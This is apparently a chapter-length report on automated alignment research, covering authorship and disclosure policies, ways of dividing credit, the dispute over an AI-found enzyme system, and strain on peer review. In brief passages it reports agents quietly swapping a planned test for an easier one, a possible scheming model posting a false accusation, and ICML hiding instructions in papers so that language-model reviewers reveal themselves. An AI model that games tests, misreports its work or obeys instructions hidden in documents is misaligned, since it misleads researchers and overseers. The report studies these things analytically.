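An agent in Chen and colleagues' study would come close to meeting the first two criteria, since it devised a method, ran the experiment and wrote a short paper about it. It could also output a sentence approving the final version. But ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it holds people responsible for whatever they submit with AI's help.

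The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, gives the same reason. In its position statement, COPE (2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Conflicts of interest are a concern in automated alignment research because when Claude agents develop a safety method and other Claude models check their work, Anthropic has an interest in the result, and only a person can declare it.

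None of these bodies bans the use of AI, but they differ over what authors must disclose. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance in January. Authors must describe their use of AI in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing, and in the methods section if it collected or analysed data. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose this use can count as misconduct.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science, is more relaxed, though its 2025 policy barred AI authors. It accepts pseudonyms as long as it has contact details for the real person. SIGCHI's *ACM Publications Policy*, a guide from ACM's group on human-computer interaction, explains that the rules also exclude collectives and other non-human authors, such as a sentient landscape. ACM changed its disclosure rules in 2026. *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) reports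 that authors no longer have to disclose AI's help with writing but must still disclose its part in the research, such as code, data or analysis. Every named author remains responsible for the entire paper.

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, backs up this responsibility with a penalty. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as saying that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were generated. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a language model's output, such as invented references, they face a one-year ban. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale.

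### The case for naming the agent

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) complain in *Project Rachel* that these rules bar an AI system from authorship even if it does 99% of the work. They compare leaving it out to *ghost authorship*, in which someone who contributed a great deal to a paper is not named on it. For example, a drug company might pay a writer to draft a report that a professor then signs. Ghost authorship misleads readers about where the work came from, and Monperrus and colleagues consider it the same offence when the hidden contributor is a language model.

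A false belief about who did the work can do practical harm. If readers think an experienced researcher ran an experiment that an agent actually ran, they may not think to look for the faults that Lee and colleagues found in agents' work, such as replacing a planned test with an easier one without saying so.

The philosopher Neil Levy attacks the publishers' reasoning more directly in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024). He accepts that AI systems cannot answer for a paper but points out that journals list many human authors who can't either. A large medical study may have one author who analysed the data and barely understands the hypothesis, and another who ran the trial at a single hospital. Often nobody understands the whole study well enough to vouch for it. In some sciences, authors depend on computer models whose development over many years nobody can now reconstruct.

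ACM lists people who died before publication as authors if their next of kin or estate agrees. This does little harm when living co-authors can answer questions and correct mistakes. Still, the exception shows that publishers sometimes separate credit from accountability.

Levy sees three options:

- **Drop accountability.** Anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution becomes an author, which might have to include AI systems.
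- **Enforce it strictly.** AI systems stay out, but so do many people who are now authors, and some large studies have no author at all.
- **Apply it locally.** Each author answers only for their own contribution. Nearly all current human authors would qualify, and AI systems still would not.

Local accountability, where each author answers for their own part, requires the least change, but it works badly for research by agents. A statistician who answers for the analysis and a doctor who answers for the clinical work can together account for the whole paper. But if an agent did the analysis, nobody answers for it unless a person takes responsibility for work they didn't do.

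The ghost-authorship argument also supports disclosure better than it supports authorship. If the methods section explains which model proposed the method, wrote the code and interpreted the results, readers know where the work came from, and listing the model as an author would tell them little more. The agent has no career that the credit would help. The argument is stronger against ACM's new rule, which lets people sign prose without disclosing that they did not write it.

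Current authorship rules may leave some papers with no legitimate author. ICMJE does not accept funding or general supervision alone as grounds for authorship. If someone pays for an agent's computing time and tells it to study deception, but does not help design the study or interpret the data, nobody qualifies as an author of the paper.

### An AI with a publication list

Monperrus and colleagues tested what an AI author could achieve without a publisher's permission. In March 2025, they began publishing papers under the name Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". A program compiled the first papers from existing literature with ScholarQA, a tool for reviewing research, and an agent running Claude 4.5 produced the later ones. The researchers limited the papers to AI in science and publishing, because mistakes there would do less harm than in medicine. Preprint servers don't accept AI authors,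 so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar indexed them.

By November, Rachel So had 16 papers. On 16 August, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* had invited her to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that she was an AI, and the researchers declined. The first documented citation of her work appeared ten days later, in a bachelor's thesis from a Swedish university. The AI search engine Perplexity also ranked one of her papers as its top source on journals' policies towards AI-generated content.

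This is thin evidence that researchers will accept an AI author. The student probably didn't know who had written the paper, and the experiment relied on people not knowing. Each paper described Rachel So as an AI scientist, but her Google Scholar profile did not make this obvious. Monperrus and colleagues rejected a more explicit name because they expected prejudice against AI to reduce her impact. By the time they wrote up the project, they still had not told the journal's editor the truth. Their results are better evidence that search engines and editors have no routine way to tell an AI author from a person. Because the papers reviewed other people's work, the project also doesn't show how an AI's own experiments would fare.

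Monperrus and colleagues used Claude 4.5 to draft parts of their article. They met the requirements of the publishers they criticise by mentioning this in the acknowledgements, not listing Claude as an author and taking full responsibility themselves.

### Identity numbers for agents

Two of the three then proposed a way to tell AI authors from human ones. Many researchers have an ORCID, a permanent number that links a person to their publications even if others share their name. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose a similar number for AI systems and have built a prototype. They set five requirements:

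- A person with an ORCID must register the agent, and the record must link to that person.
- Each number must refer to one agent and stay with it.
- The record must name the model, its version, the operator and the date of creation.
- Publishers and databases must be able to read the number automatically.
- Anyone must be able to look it up.

The scheme separates credit for a paper from responsibility for its errors. An agent could have a list of publications, but if one of its papers contained made-up data, the record would lead to the person who deployed the agent. Vidal and Monperrus do not take a position on whether journals should accept AI authors, but they argue that journals need reliable identifiers either way. The platform aiXiv already publishes AI-generated research, and AgentRxiv lets agents post papers and build on one another's work.

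Someone who wants to pass off an agent's paper as their own can leave the agent unregistered, so Vidal and Monperrus are too optimistic when they claim that the numbers would make disclosure enforceable instead of voluntary. The numbers would help honest authors be clear and help editors trace the operator of a registered agent, but they would not stop the kind of fraud Vidal and Monperrus mention, in which somebody published an AI-generated article under a real researcher's name without his knowledge.

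It is also unclear what counts as one agent. In the weak-teacher experiment, nine copies of the same model shared code and findings, and they could reasonably share one number or have nine. Vidal and Monperrus leave this choice to the operator, who may also keep the old number after switching to a new model. Readers could then infer little about the next paper from a long history of sound ones. The minimum record also need not describe the software around the model, although that software can greatly affect an agent's performance.

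### LessWrong and the author's testimony

Much alignment research is posted on internet forums before or instead of being published in a journal. LessWrong is one of the most important of these forums, and in 2026 its moderators began enforcing their rules more strictly, partly because people were submitting so much AI-written text.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put AI-written text in a marked block that names the model. This includes AI-written text that a person later edited and human-written text that a model heavily edited. The policy exempts light editing, code, and facts and arguments that an author found with AI's help but expressed in their own words. A detector automatically rejects posts with too much unmarked AI text, even from established users.

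The moderators' main reason is that a post is its author's testimony. When a researcher writes that a result surprised them, or that they are confident a detector works, readers learn what the researcher believes and can ask about the reasons for it. If a model wrote the sentence, the researcher may reread it and realize they aren't confident. The sentence would be just as misleading if another person had written it, so the argument doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs.

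One of the moderators gave a different reason. He thought that people who publish a text implicitly vouch that each statement in it is worth reading, even if it isn't their own opinion, and that AI text undermines this too.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, objected that the rule seemed to cover his own posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his style and then edits the result. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written every word. A moderator answered that people, including many of the site's most highly rated users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand by a text that much. The moderators were still happy with Nanda's posts, which scored zero on their detector. Sincere authors may therefore misjudge what they are vouching for, though the only evidence for this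 is the moderators' experience.

### When an agent has something to say

LessWrong has had separate rules for posts by agents since 2025. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allows an agent to be a co-author, but the primary author must be a person with an existing account who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it.

The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future, even if somebody wants the information kept secret. This is most likely to apply to an agent that is the only copy of its kind, is at least as capable as any system experts know of, and is not publicly known to exist. For example, it would cover a secret model that had found evidence of its developer hiding a dangerous result.

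Nobody would be accountable for such a post, so readers would lose the usual reason for trusting testimony and would have to rely on whatever evidence the agent could supply. A scheming model could also abuse the exception to spread a false accusation. This arrangement is reasonable as an emergency measure but would be a bad basis for ordinary research.

### Should good research need a label?

Critics of LessWrong's approach want moderators to judge research by its quality, whoever or whatever produced it. In the discussion of *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one reader argued that an entirely AI-generated post should be welcome if it passes every quality check, and that the site could list the model as the primary author. Someone replied that people who can't write well usually can't tell good writing from bad, and that the AI text they submit is much worse on average.

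The objection is more serious for automated alignment research. A researcher might spend weeks guiding agents to a sound result, then have to publish the agents' account in the same kind of block as text someone generated in a minute. If readers have learned to skip those blocks, the researcher has little reason to share the work there. But the researcher can avoid the label by writing the account themselves, which should take a small fraction of the time spent on the research. Anyone who can't explain the result in their own words probably doesn't understand it well enough to vouch for it.

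Judging research only by its merits also assumes that readers can see those merits, but they can't if a paper misdescribes its experiments. The critics' argument is stronger when readers can check a result without trusting anyone, as with a proof in Lean or a training method that others can quickly rerun on a public benchmark.

The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, has chosen a looser rule. Its moderators first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some authors disclosed things they didn't need to, and others posted careless AI text with a note claiming substantial edits. Under the July 2026 version of the *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, authors no longer have to disclose anything. A program called Pangram scans each post, and the site labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or adds no label. The moderators set the thresholds so that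 some posts with a little AI text get no label. They also move low-quality posts off the front page, and expect these to include nearly all entirely AI-written posts.

One reader of the policy saw no reason to treat AI differently from human ghostwriters, since busy senior researchers often talk through an idea and let a junior colleague write it up. But the junior colleague understands the subject and can object when the senior one gets something wrong, or explain the text to readers later. Another reader pointed out that the rule covers only drafting, so someone can accept an AI's faulty findings and report them in prose they wrote themselves.

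The same gap exists on LessWrong, and it becomes clear when the rules stand side by side:

| | If AI helped to write the text | If AI did part of the research |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Authors disclose it | Authors disclose it |
| ACM (2026) | No disclosure needed | Authors disclose it |
| LessWrong | Authors mark the text, unless AI only edited it lightly | No disclosure needed if a person wrote the text |
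| EA Forum | The site labels the post | No disclosure needed |

A person could run fifty agents for a week, describe the results in their own words and post them on either forum without a label. When the claim is that a training method makes models honest, who designed and ran the tests matters more than who chose the words. ACM's rule therefore suits automated alignment research better than the forums' rules do, although the forums protect something that ACM has given up.

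### Answering for work that nobody could check

All these rules rely on a person taking responsibility for what the agents did. If researchers publish a method an agent devised to counter deception and it causes harm, they can withdraw the claim, warn the method's users and accept the damage to their reputations. They can do this even if they never understood the method.

It is harder for researchers to vouch for the agents' work in advance. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and one person spending an hour on the record of each would need about 40 working weeks to read them all. The researchers could read the ten winning methods closely, but for the rest they would have to rely on the Claude models that searched the records for cheating.

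Levy notes a weaker reading of ICMJE's accountability condition, under which an author doesn't have to know that every part of the work is right but must be able to get any question about it investigated. People can meet this standard for agents' work, provided they kept the logs, code and trained models. Levy considers it too weak, because a coordinator who took no part in the research could meet it. But ICMJE's other conditions would already exclude the coordinator, so this is less of a problem than he suggests.

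The weaker standard, a promise to investigate, fails on hard-to-supervise tasks, where possibly no investigation could settle the question. An author can keep the promise and still miss the error, so Bowkis and colleagues' worry about such tasks also applies to accountability.

Penalties can't make up for this. Suppose a paper by agents has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, other researchers would discover the error 20% of the time, and discovery would cost the author the equivalent of 250 working days. The expected cost is

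$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 250 = 5 \text{ days}$$

An author has reason to spend up to five days on a check that would catch every such error, and up to two and a half days on one that would catch half of them. If the author has no way to find the error, the penalty gives no reason to check and can only discourage publication. A one-year ban may therefore work well against invented references, which anyone can look up in minutes, but it will do much less about a subtle flaw in an agent's experiment.

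A reader of LessWrong's new policy suggested a way an agent might answer for itself, which is to give each model a permanent account with a memory. The model could then endorse posts it had helped to write, or refuse to, and earn a reputation. Its endorsements would provide a second opinion. But a bad reputation punishes only someone who cares about it, and there is no good evidence yet that an agent does. The account also couldn't compensate anyone or stop a developer from using a faulty method.

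A company can do both. A company that relies on a result to release a model is probably better placed to answer for that result than three employees who face, at worst, a retraction or a ban. Authorship rules don't provide for this, because they assign responsibility to individuals and, in ACM's case, exclude collectives. Responsibility for using a result would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or the law.

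Authors could at least state more precisely what they take responsibility for. Levy is the named *guarantor* of his own article, the person responsible for the content as a whole. A paper based on agents' work could name a guarantor too, and list what that person checked, what only automated monitors checked and what nobody checked. For the deception study, what nobody checked might include long conversations, or models far larger than those in the experiments. A developer deciding whether to use the method would learn more from that list than from a general promise of full responsibility.

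## How can credit for joint work be assigned?

Naming a guarantor settles who answers for a paper, but many others may deserve credit for what is in it. For example, the best method that Anthropic's agents found against sycophancy closed 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. At least six parties could claim a part in it:

- The people who posed the problem. Earlier researchers described sycophancy in language models, and Chen and colleagues chose it as one of their ten failures.
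- The builders of the benchmarks, who gave the agents a score to raise.
- The authors of the methods the agents reused. Nearly all the agents' proposals relied on one published technique.
- The operators. Chen and colleagues built the agents' software, picked the target model and decided which results to trust.
- The developer of the model. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the agents.
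- The agent, which worked out the details, wrote the code and made changes after seeing the scores.

Even the last claim is hard to assign to a single agent, because five copies of the model worked on the problem and read one another's results.

### Contributor-role statements

Many journals ask authors to state who did what. According to Mo, scientists developed these statements when papers from very large projects began to list thousands of authors. A common format, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), has 14 roles, including conceptualisation, methodology, software, supervision and writing the first draft. An author can have several roles and can share any of them with others.

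CRediT was designed for people, and it has no separate role for instructing an AI model or checking its output. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, want contribution statements to recognise such work, including designing prompts and setting an agent's constraints. Mo would instead have papers declare what AI did, in categories such as suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data, and name the person responsible for verifying each part. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, point out that a yes-or-no declaration of AI use would treat someone who used AI to polish their English the same as someone who had it produce the statistical analysis.

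For the sycophancy method, a contribution statement might list the agents under methodology and software, and Chen and colleagues under conceptualisation, supervision and validation. This is more informative than a list of authors, but it doesn't show how much each contribution mattered. "Methodology" could mean inventing a training technique or adjusting the settings of an old one. The people who invented the published technique would be cited but not listed, because contribution statements cover only work on the paper itself.

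Contribution statements also depend on authors' honesty. Castellacci and colleagues cite findings that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model, and that disclosing AI's help lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Researchers therefore have a reason to play down an agent's part in their work, while a company that sells the agent has a reason to exaggerate it.

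### A test of causal contribution

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that credit should depend on who caused the discovery intellectually, whoever wrote the paper. King helped create Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. He would give an AI system substantive credit when there is evidence that it did the following:

1. It generated the essential new hypothesis.
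2. It designed the decisive experiment or proof.
3. It produced the central interpretation.
4. It contributed in a way without which the discovery would probably not have happened.

King's test is very strict because it requires all of these conditions. A person who thought of the hypothesis but left the experiment to a colleague would fail it. Requiring the fourth condition and any one of the others seems more sensible.

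Even then, the sycophancy agents have a weak claim to credit. Their main idea came from the literature, and people chose the benchmarks and decided what the results meant. Their best argument is that they designed the version of the method that beat every human idea. The agent that developed the label-correcting method in the weak-teacher experiment has a stronger claim, because it combined familiar statistical techniques in a new way, and King accepts that recombining known ideas can be creative.

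The fourth condition gives odd results when several contributors could each have succeeded without the others. If two agents find the same method on the same afternoon, neither meets the condition, because the other would still have made the discovery. This is especially likely with copies of one model, but it can also happen with people and agents. Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well without a researcher's idea as with one, so the researchers would usually deserve no credit under this condition, even when the agents built on their ideas.

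### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, handles these cases better. It is the average of what a contributor adds on joining a project, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a person working alone would achieve 0.2 of a result, an agent working alone would achieve 0.3, and the two together achieve all of it, or 1. If the person joins first, they add 0.2. If they join second, they add 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The shares are

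$$\text{person} = \frac{0.2 + (1 - 0.3)}{2} = 0.45 \qquad \text{agent} = \frac{0.3 + (1 - 0.2)}{2} = 0.55$$

Each contributor keeps the credit for what they would have achieved alone, and they equally split the remaining 0.5, which they could achieve only together. The two agents that found the same method on the same afternoon would each get half the credit.

A contributor can also make a result worse. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Suppose the agent would achieve 0.6 alone, the person 0.2 alone, and the two together 0.5. Adding the person to the agent lowers the result by 0.1, so the person's share is (0.2 − 0.1)/2, or 0.05, and the agent's is 0.45.

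The shares also depend on how many contributors there are. If one person and one agent produce a result together, and neither could achieve anything alone, each gets half. If the operator instead runs nine copies of the agent, any one of which would have been enough, the person's share rises to 90% and the copies divide the other 10%. If all nine copies were necessary, the person would get only 10%. The formula doesn't determine whether copies of one model count as one contributor or as nine, so someone has to decide.

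### Why nobody knows what each would have done alone

Most discoveries happen once, so researchers have to guess how far each contributor would have got without the others. In the first example, raising the estimate of what the agent would have achieved alone from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the person's share from 0.45 to 0.30.

The calculation needs a value for every group the contributors could form, and the number of groups grows quickly with the number of contributors. The six parties to the sycophancy method could form 63. Groups without the model's developer couldn't produce anything, since they would have no agent. But each of the others would need its own search, so testing them all would be expensive. Tomašev and colleagues warn that exact calculations of this kind may not be feasible and consider finding a good approximation an open problem.

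Gradable tasks are a partial exception, because researchers can repeat a search with one ingredient missing. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents closed 29% of the gap on sycophancy with a literature survey and 21% without it. A survey can't train a model by itself, so alone it would close none of the gap. The Shapley value averages what each contributor adds when it comes first and when it comes second. This gives the agents (21 + 29)/2, or 25 points, and the survey (0 + 8)/2, or 4 points, which is about 14% of the credit.

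That almost certainly gives the literature too little credit. Claude had probably learned much of it in training, so the agents could still draw on it without the survey. The eight-point difference may also be partly due to chance. To measure the literature's contribution properly, researchers would have to train a model that had never seen it.

### Calculating shares from a provenance record

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose calculating shares of credit from a *provenance record*, a log of which person or system contributed each idea, decision, piece of code or text, and when. They would adapt W3C PROV, a standard for describing where data came from, and store the log so that nobody could alter it later. The log would link each result to the data, instructions and earlier results used to produce it.

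When someone pays to use a discovery, a program would follow these links and divide the money. In one example, the data supplier receives a licence fee, the developer of the AI model receives a "compute dividend", the human expert who set the agent's constraints receives the main reward, and the agent receives nothing. Google DeepMind develops AI models, so it would presumably benefit from such a dividend.

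The links show that a contribution was used, but not how much it was worth. Somebody still has to decide how to divide the money between the data supplier and the expert. Tomašev and colleagues suggest judging an idea's importance with measures like PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. In Chen and colleagues' study, all the methods that received a score depended on the same scoring program, so that program would probably rank very high. A clever trick that only the winning method used would rank low. People could also add unnecessary links to raise their own share.

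Some credit could be withheld until people know what a discovery is worth. Tomašev and colleagues note that it is easier to agree on what has been valuable than to predict what will be. If developers still use the sycophancy method in five years, its inventors will deserve more credit than a good benchmark score justifies now. But there is no objective measure of impact, and citation counts are a poor substitute for one.

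A provenance record is more useful as evidence of who contributed what than as a formula for dividing credit. King wants it to include prompts, retrieved information, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs, criticisms, decisions about experiments and human interventions. Without these, he argues, it may be impossible to tell a machine's discovery from a person's discovery that a machine has reworded. Someone still has to judge how significant each intervention was. Replacing an empty reagent bottle is trivial, but a hint that corrects a failing line of reasoning may be the most important step in the project.

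A log that starts when the agent begins work leaves out what its model learned in training. Castellacci and colleagues point out that generative models combine ideas from huge numbers of documents without preserving links to the sources. The log can show that an agent opened a paper, but not that its model had already learned the idea from someone else's work.

### The dispute over an enzyme system

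This gap became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding a "Claude-led discovery".

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports Anthropic's account of the discovery. The company's biologists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which the search then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the microbial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART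 and said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had not yet published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models.

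The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* gives more of Mestre's account. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA molecules associated with them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He also says the group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

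Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledges that earlier research identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. NDTV adds that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic has not published the research in a peer-reviewed journal.

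Both accounts could be true if Mestre's group found the system first and Claude later found it independently. The priority rule would then favour Mestre only if it counts unpublished discoveries.

Records could settle most of the factual questions. Mestre's dated drafts and data files could show what his group knew and when. Anthropic's prompts and logs could show how much its scientists guided the search, and its training data could show whether Claude had learned from his drafts. But The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe their exact prompts, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the training data.

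An independent auditor could search that data for Mestre's drafts without making either public. Anthropic could also repeat the search for the pattern with an older version of Claude, trained before he uploaded the drafts. If the older version found the pattern, the drafts were probably unnecessary. If it didn't, the reason may be that it lacked the drafts or that it was less capable.

King's fourth condition leads to two answers here. Anthropic's team would probably not have found the system without Claude, but if Mestre's group already had it, other scientists would probably have learned about it anyway.

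A similar disagreement followed OpenAI's claim to have solved a famous mathematics problem, because a leading mathematician had been using the company's AI to work on it. The same could happen in alignment if a researcher used Claude to develop an idea for making models more honest, and Anthropic's agents proposed it a few months later. Dated notes would help show that the researcher had the idea first, but only Anthropic could show where the agents got it.

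### What credit is for

One reason to give credit is to reward people, so that they and others do more good work. Castellacci and colleagues warn that if AI makes it harder to identify who had an idea first, researchers will have less reason to invest in original work. An agent has no use for such a reward, and any money paid to one would presumably go to whoever owns it. For the sycophancy method, it makes more sense to reward the people who built the benchmarks and invented the technique, because future searches will need more benchmarks and new techniques.

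Patent law also reserves this kind of reward for people. Applicants in several countries named an AI system, DABUS, as an inventor, and Castellacci and colleagues report that the rulings consistently allowed only natural persons to be inventors. If no person contributed enough to qualify, the discovery may be unpatentable, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that companies may then keep it secret.

Credit also builds a reputation, which helps others predict what someone can do. Castellacci and colleagues point out that universities hire and promote people partly on reputation. If a researcher takes credit for an agent's work, a hiring committee learns little about the researcher. An agent's reputation can be informative too, since someone choosing a model for a new search would want to know how Claude Opus 4.8 had done on earlier ones, including where it failed, and what software it ran in.

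The best reason to record an agent's contributions is to trace errors. Suppose researchers discover that one version of a model often misreads a benchmark's scoring rule. With good records, they could find every study in which that version handled the benchmark and recheck the results. Tomašev and colleagues want it to be clear which person or AI system took each action and why, so that reviewers can tell whether a failure came from an experiment's design or its execution.

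Fractional shares of credit don't help much with tracing errors. An agent with 2% of the credit may have written the line of code that invalidates the result, so the record has to include contributions too small to earn a reward.

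## What does automation do to research communities?

A record of who did what exposes errors only if somebody has time to read it. With agents, papers take much less work to produce, but people still have to review them, learn from them and decide which to trust. Most of the evidence on how communities cope comes from science at large and from the machine-learning conferences where many alignment researchers publish, and much less comes from alignment research itself.

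### More papers, but too few senior reviewers

Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, as Kim, Deng and colleagues report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Submissions to AAAI, another large AI conference, rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in one year, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that rising submission counts don't establish that automation caused the growth. Machine learning was already expanding fast before agents could write a whole paper. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) counts 1,565 reviewed submissions to ICLR in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. There were 7,262 in 2024, so the conference grew by about 36% a year until then and about 64% a year afterwards. AI may explain some of the acceleration by making papers easier to write, but so may an influx of new researchers.

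Conferences have mostly found enough reviewers. ICML, for example, requires some authors to review other people's papers. ICLR papers received an average of 3.9 reviews in 2026, up from 3.0 in 2019. The shortage is of area chairs, the more experienced researchers who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives these figures:

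| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Change | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | +60% | 15,671 | 21,575 | +38% |
| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | +105% | 13,640 | 20,518 | +50% |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | +32% | 1,393 | 1,663 | +19% |

These are lists of names, so they don't measure how many hours people worked or how much they knew. A conference that doubles its reviewers in a year has probably recruited many with little experience, which leaves each area chair with more mistakes to correct.

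### AI-written papers and reviews

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, the detector that the EA Forum uses, classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. It flagged more than half the text in only 9% of the submitted papers. Pangram's maker sells the detector, so it has a financial interest in such findings.

The results also depend on the detector's settings. NeurIPS (2026) ran Pangram on its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, and 28.2% got the highest score for AI writing. When the organisers had Pangram judge passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the share fell to 2.2%. But with the shorter passages, none of ten papers written by ChatGPT got the highest score.

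The change from 2025 to 2026 is more informative, because the settings were the same in both years. The share of position papers with at least half their text flagged rose from 28.5% to 70.5%. In a sample from the datasets and evaluations track, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7%.

Fabricated references have also become more common. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference per 2,828 papers in 2023 and one per 277 in early 2026.

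### What the venues did

NeurIPS had told authors to write the text of position papers themselves. It rejected 178 submissions without review and asked for proof of compliance for another 123. ICLR allowed AI-written text if authors disclosed it, but rejected papers with invented references. ICLR (2026) reports that its software raised many false alarms, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. Enforcing the rules therefore took up more of the conference's already scarce time.

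Other venues limited what they accepted. The social science archive SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). The machine-learning journal TMLR has introduced annual quotas. Someone who always submits alone can submit two papers a year, or four if they are also an active reviewer.

ICML let reviewers work under one of two rules. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review but not for judging the work. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each paper for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 795 reviews failed this test. The organisers rejected 497 papers because the author designated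 to review for the conference had broken the ban.

The trap caught only reviewers who gave a language model the whole file and copied its output. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way the rule prohibited. Some blamed their workload.

ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two rules at random. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores or decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the looser rule were slightly longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. These results are reassuring about the choice of rule, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of using language models, because many reviewers under the ban used them anyway. They also don't show which reviews were correct.

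Language models might also reduce reviewers' workload. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which human reviewers caught a deliberately planted flaw in only one of 79 reviews, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. In another experiment, at ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were more informative. In 2026, AAAI added an official AI review to at least two human ones. But in a survey cited by *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

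### A workshop close to alignment

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research into models' internal workings, provides some of the few figures from a field close to alignment. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of submissions, as one would expect if agents were replacing co-authors, but the organisers did not try to separate the causes of growth.

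The organisers ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the papers and reviews. Almost every review in 2024 appeared to be human-written, but in 2026 the detector flagged every passage in 17% of reviews. Twenty-four heavily AI-written papers had both a review that seemed AI-written and one that seemed human-written. The seemingly AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. If this held more widely, an increase in AI-written reviews would make it easier for AI-written papers to be accepted, and so encourage more of them. But 24 papers is a small sample, and reviewers who delegate their work may be more lenient anyway.

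The workshop still seemed able to pick out its best papers. More than 90% of the papers it chose for a spotlight had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The detector measures only writing style, so agents may have run the experiments behind these papers too.

Software does much of the screening of posts on the forums. LessWrong's moderators adopted their original *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* because more and more posts looked AI-written. A reader later counted about a dozen manual rejections for AI writing over six months in the site's public list of rejections, and software had made nearly all the others. An automatic filter takes little effort to run, but it selects for style, and the moderators still have to judge the research in whatever gets through.

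### More papers per scientist, on fewer topics

Even if reviewers could keep up, a community could produce more papers while exploring less. In the largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

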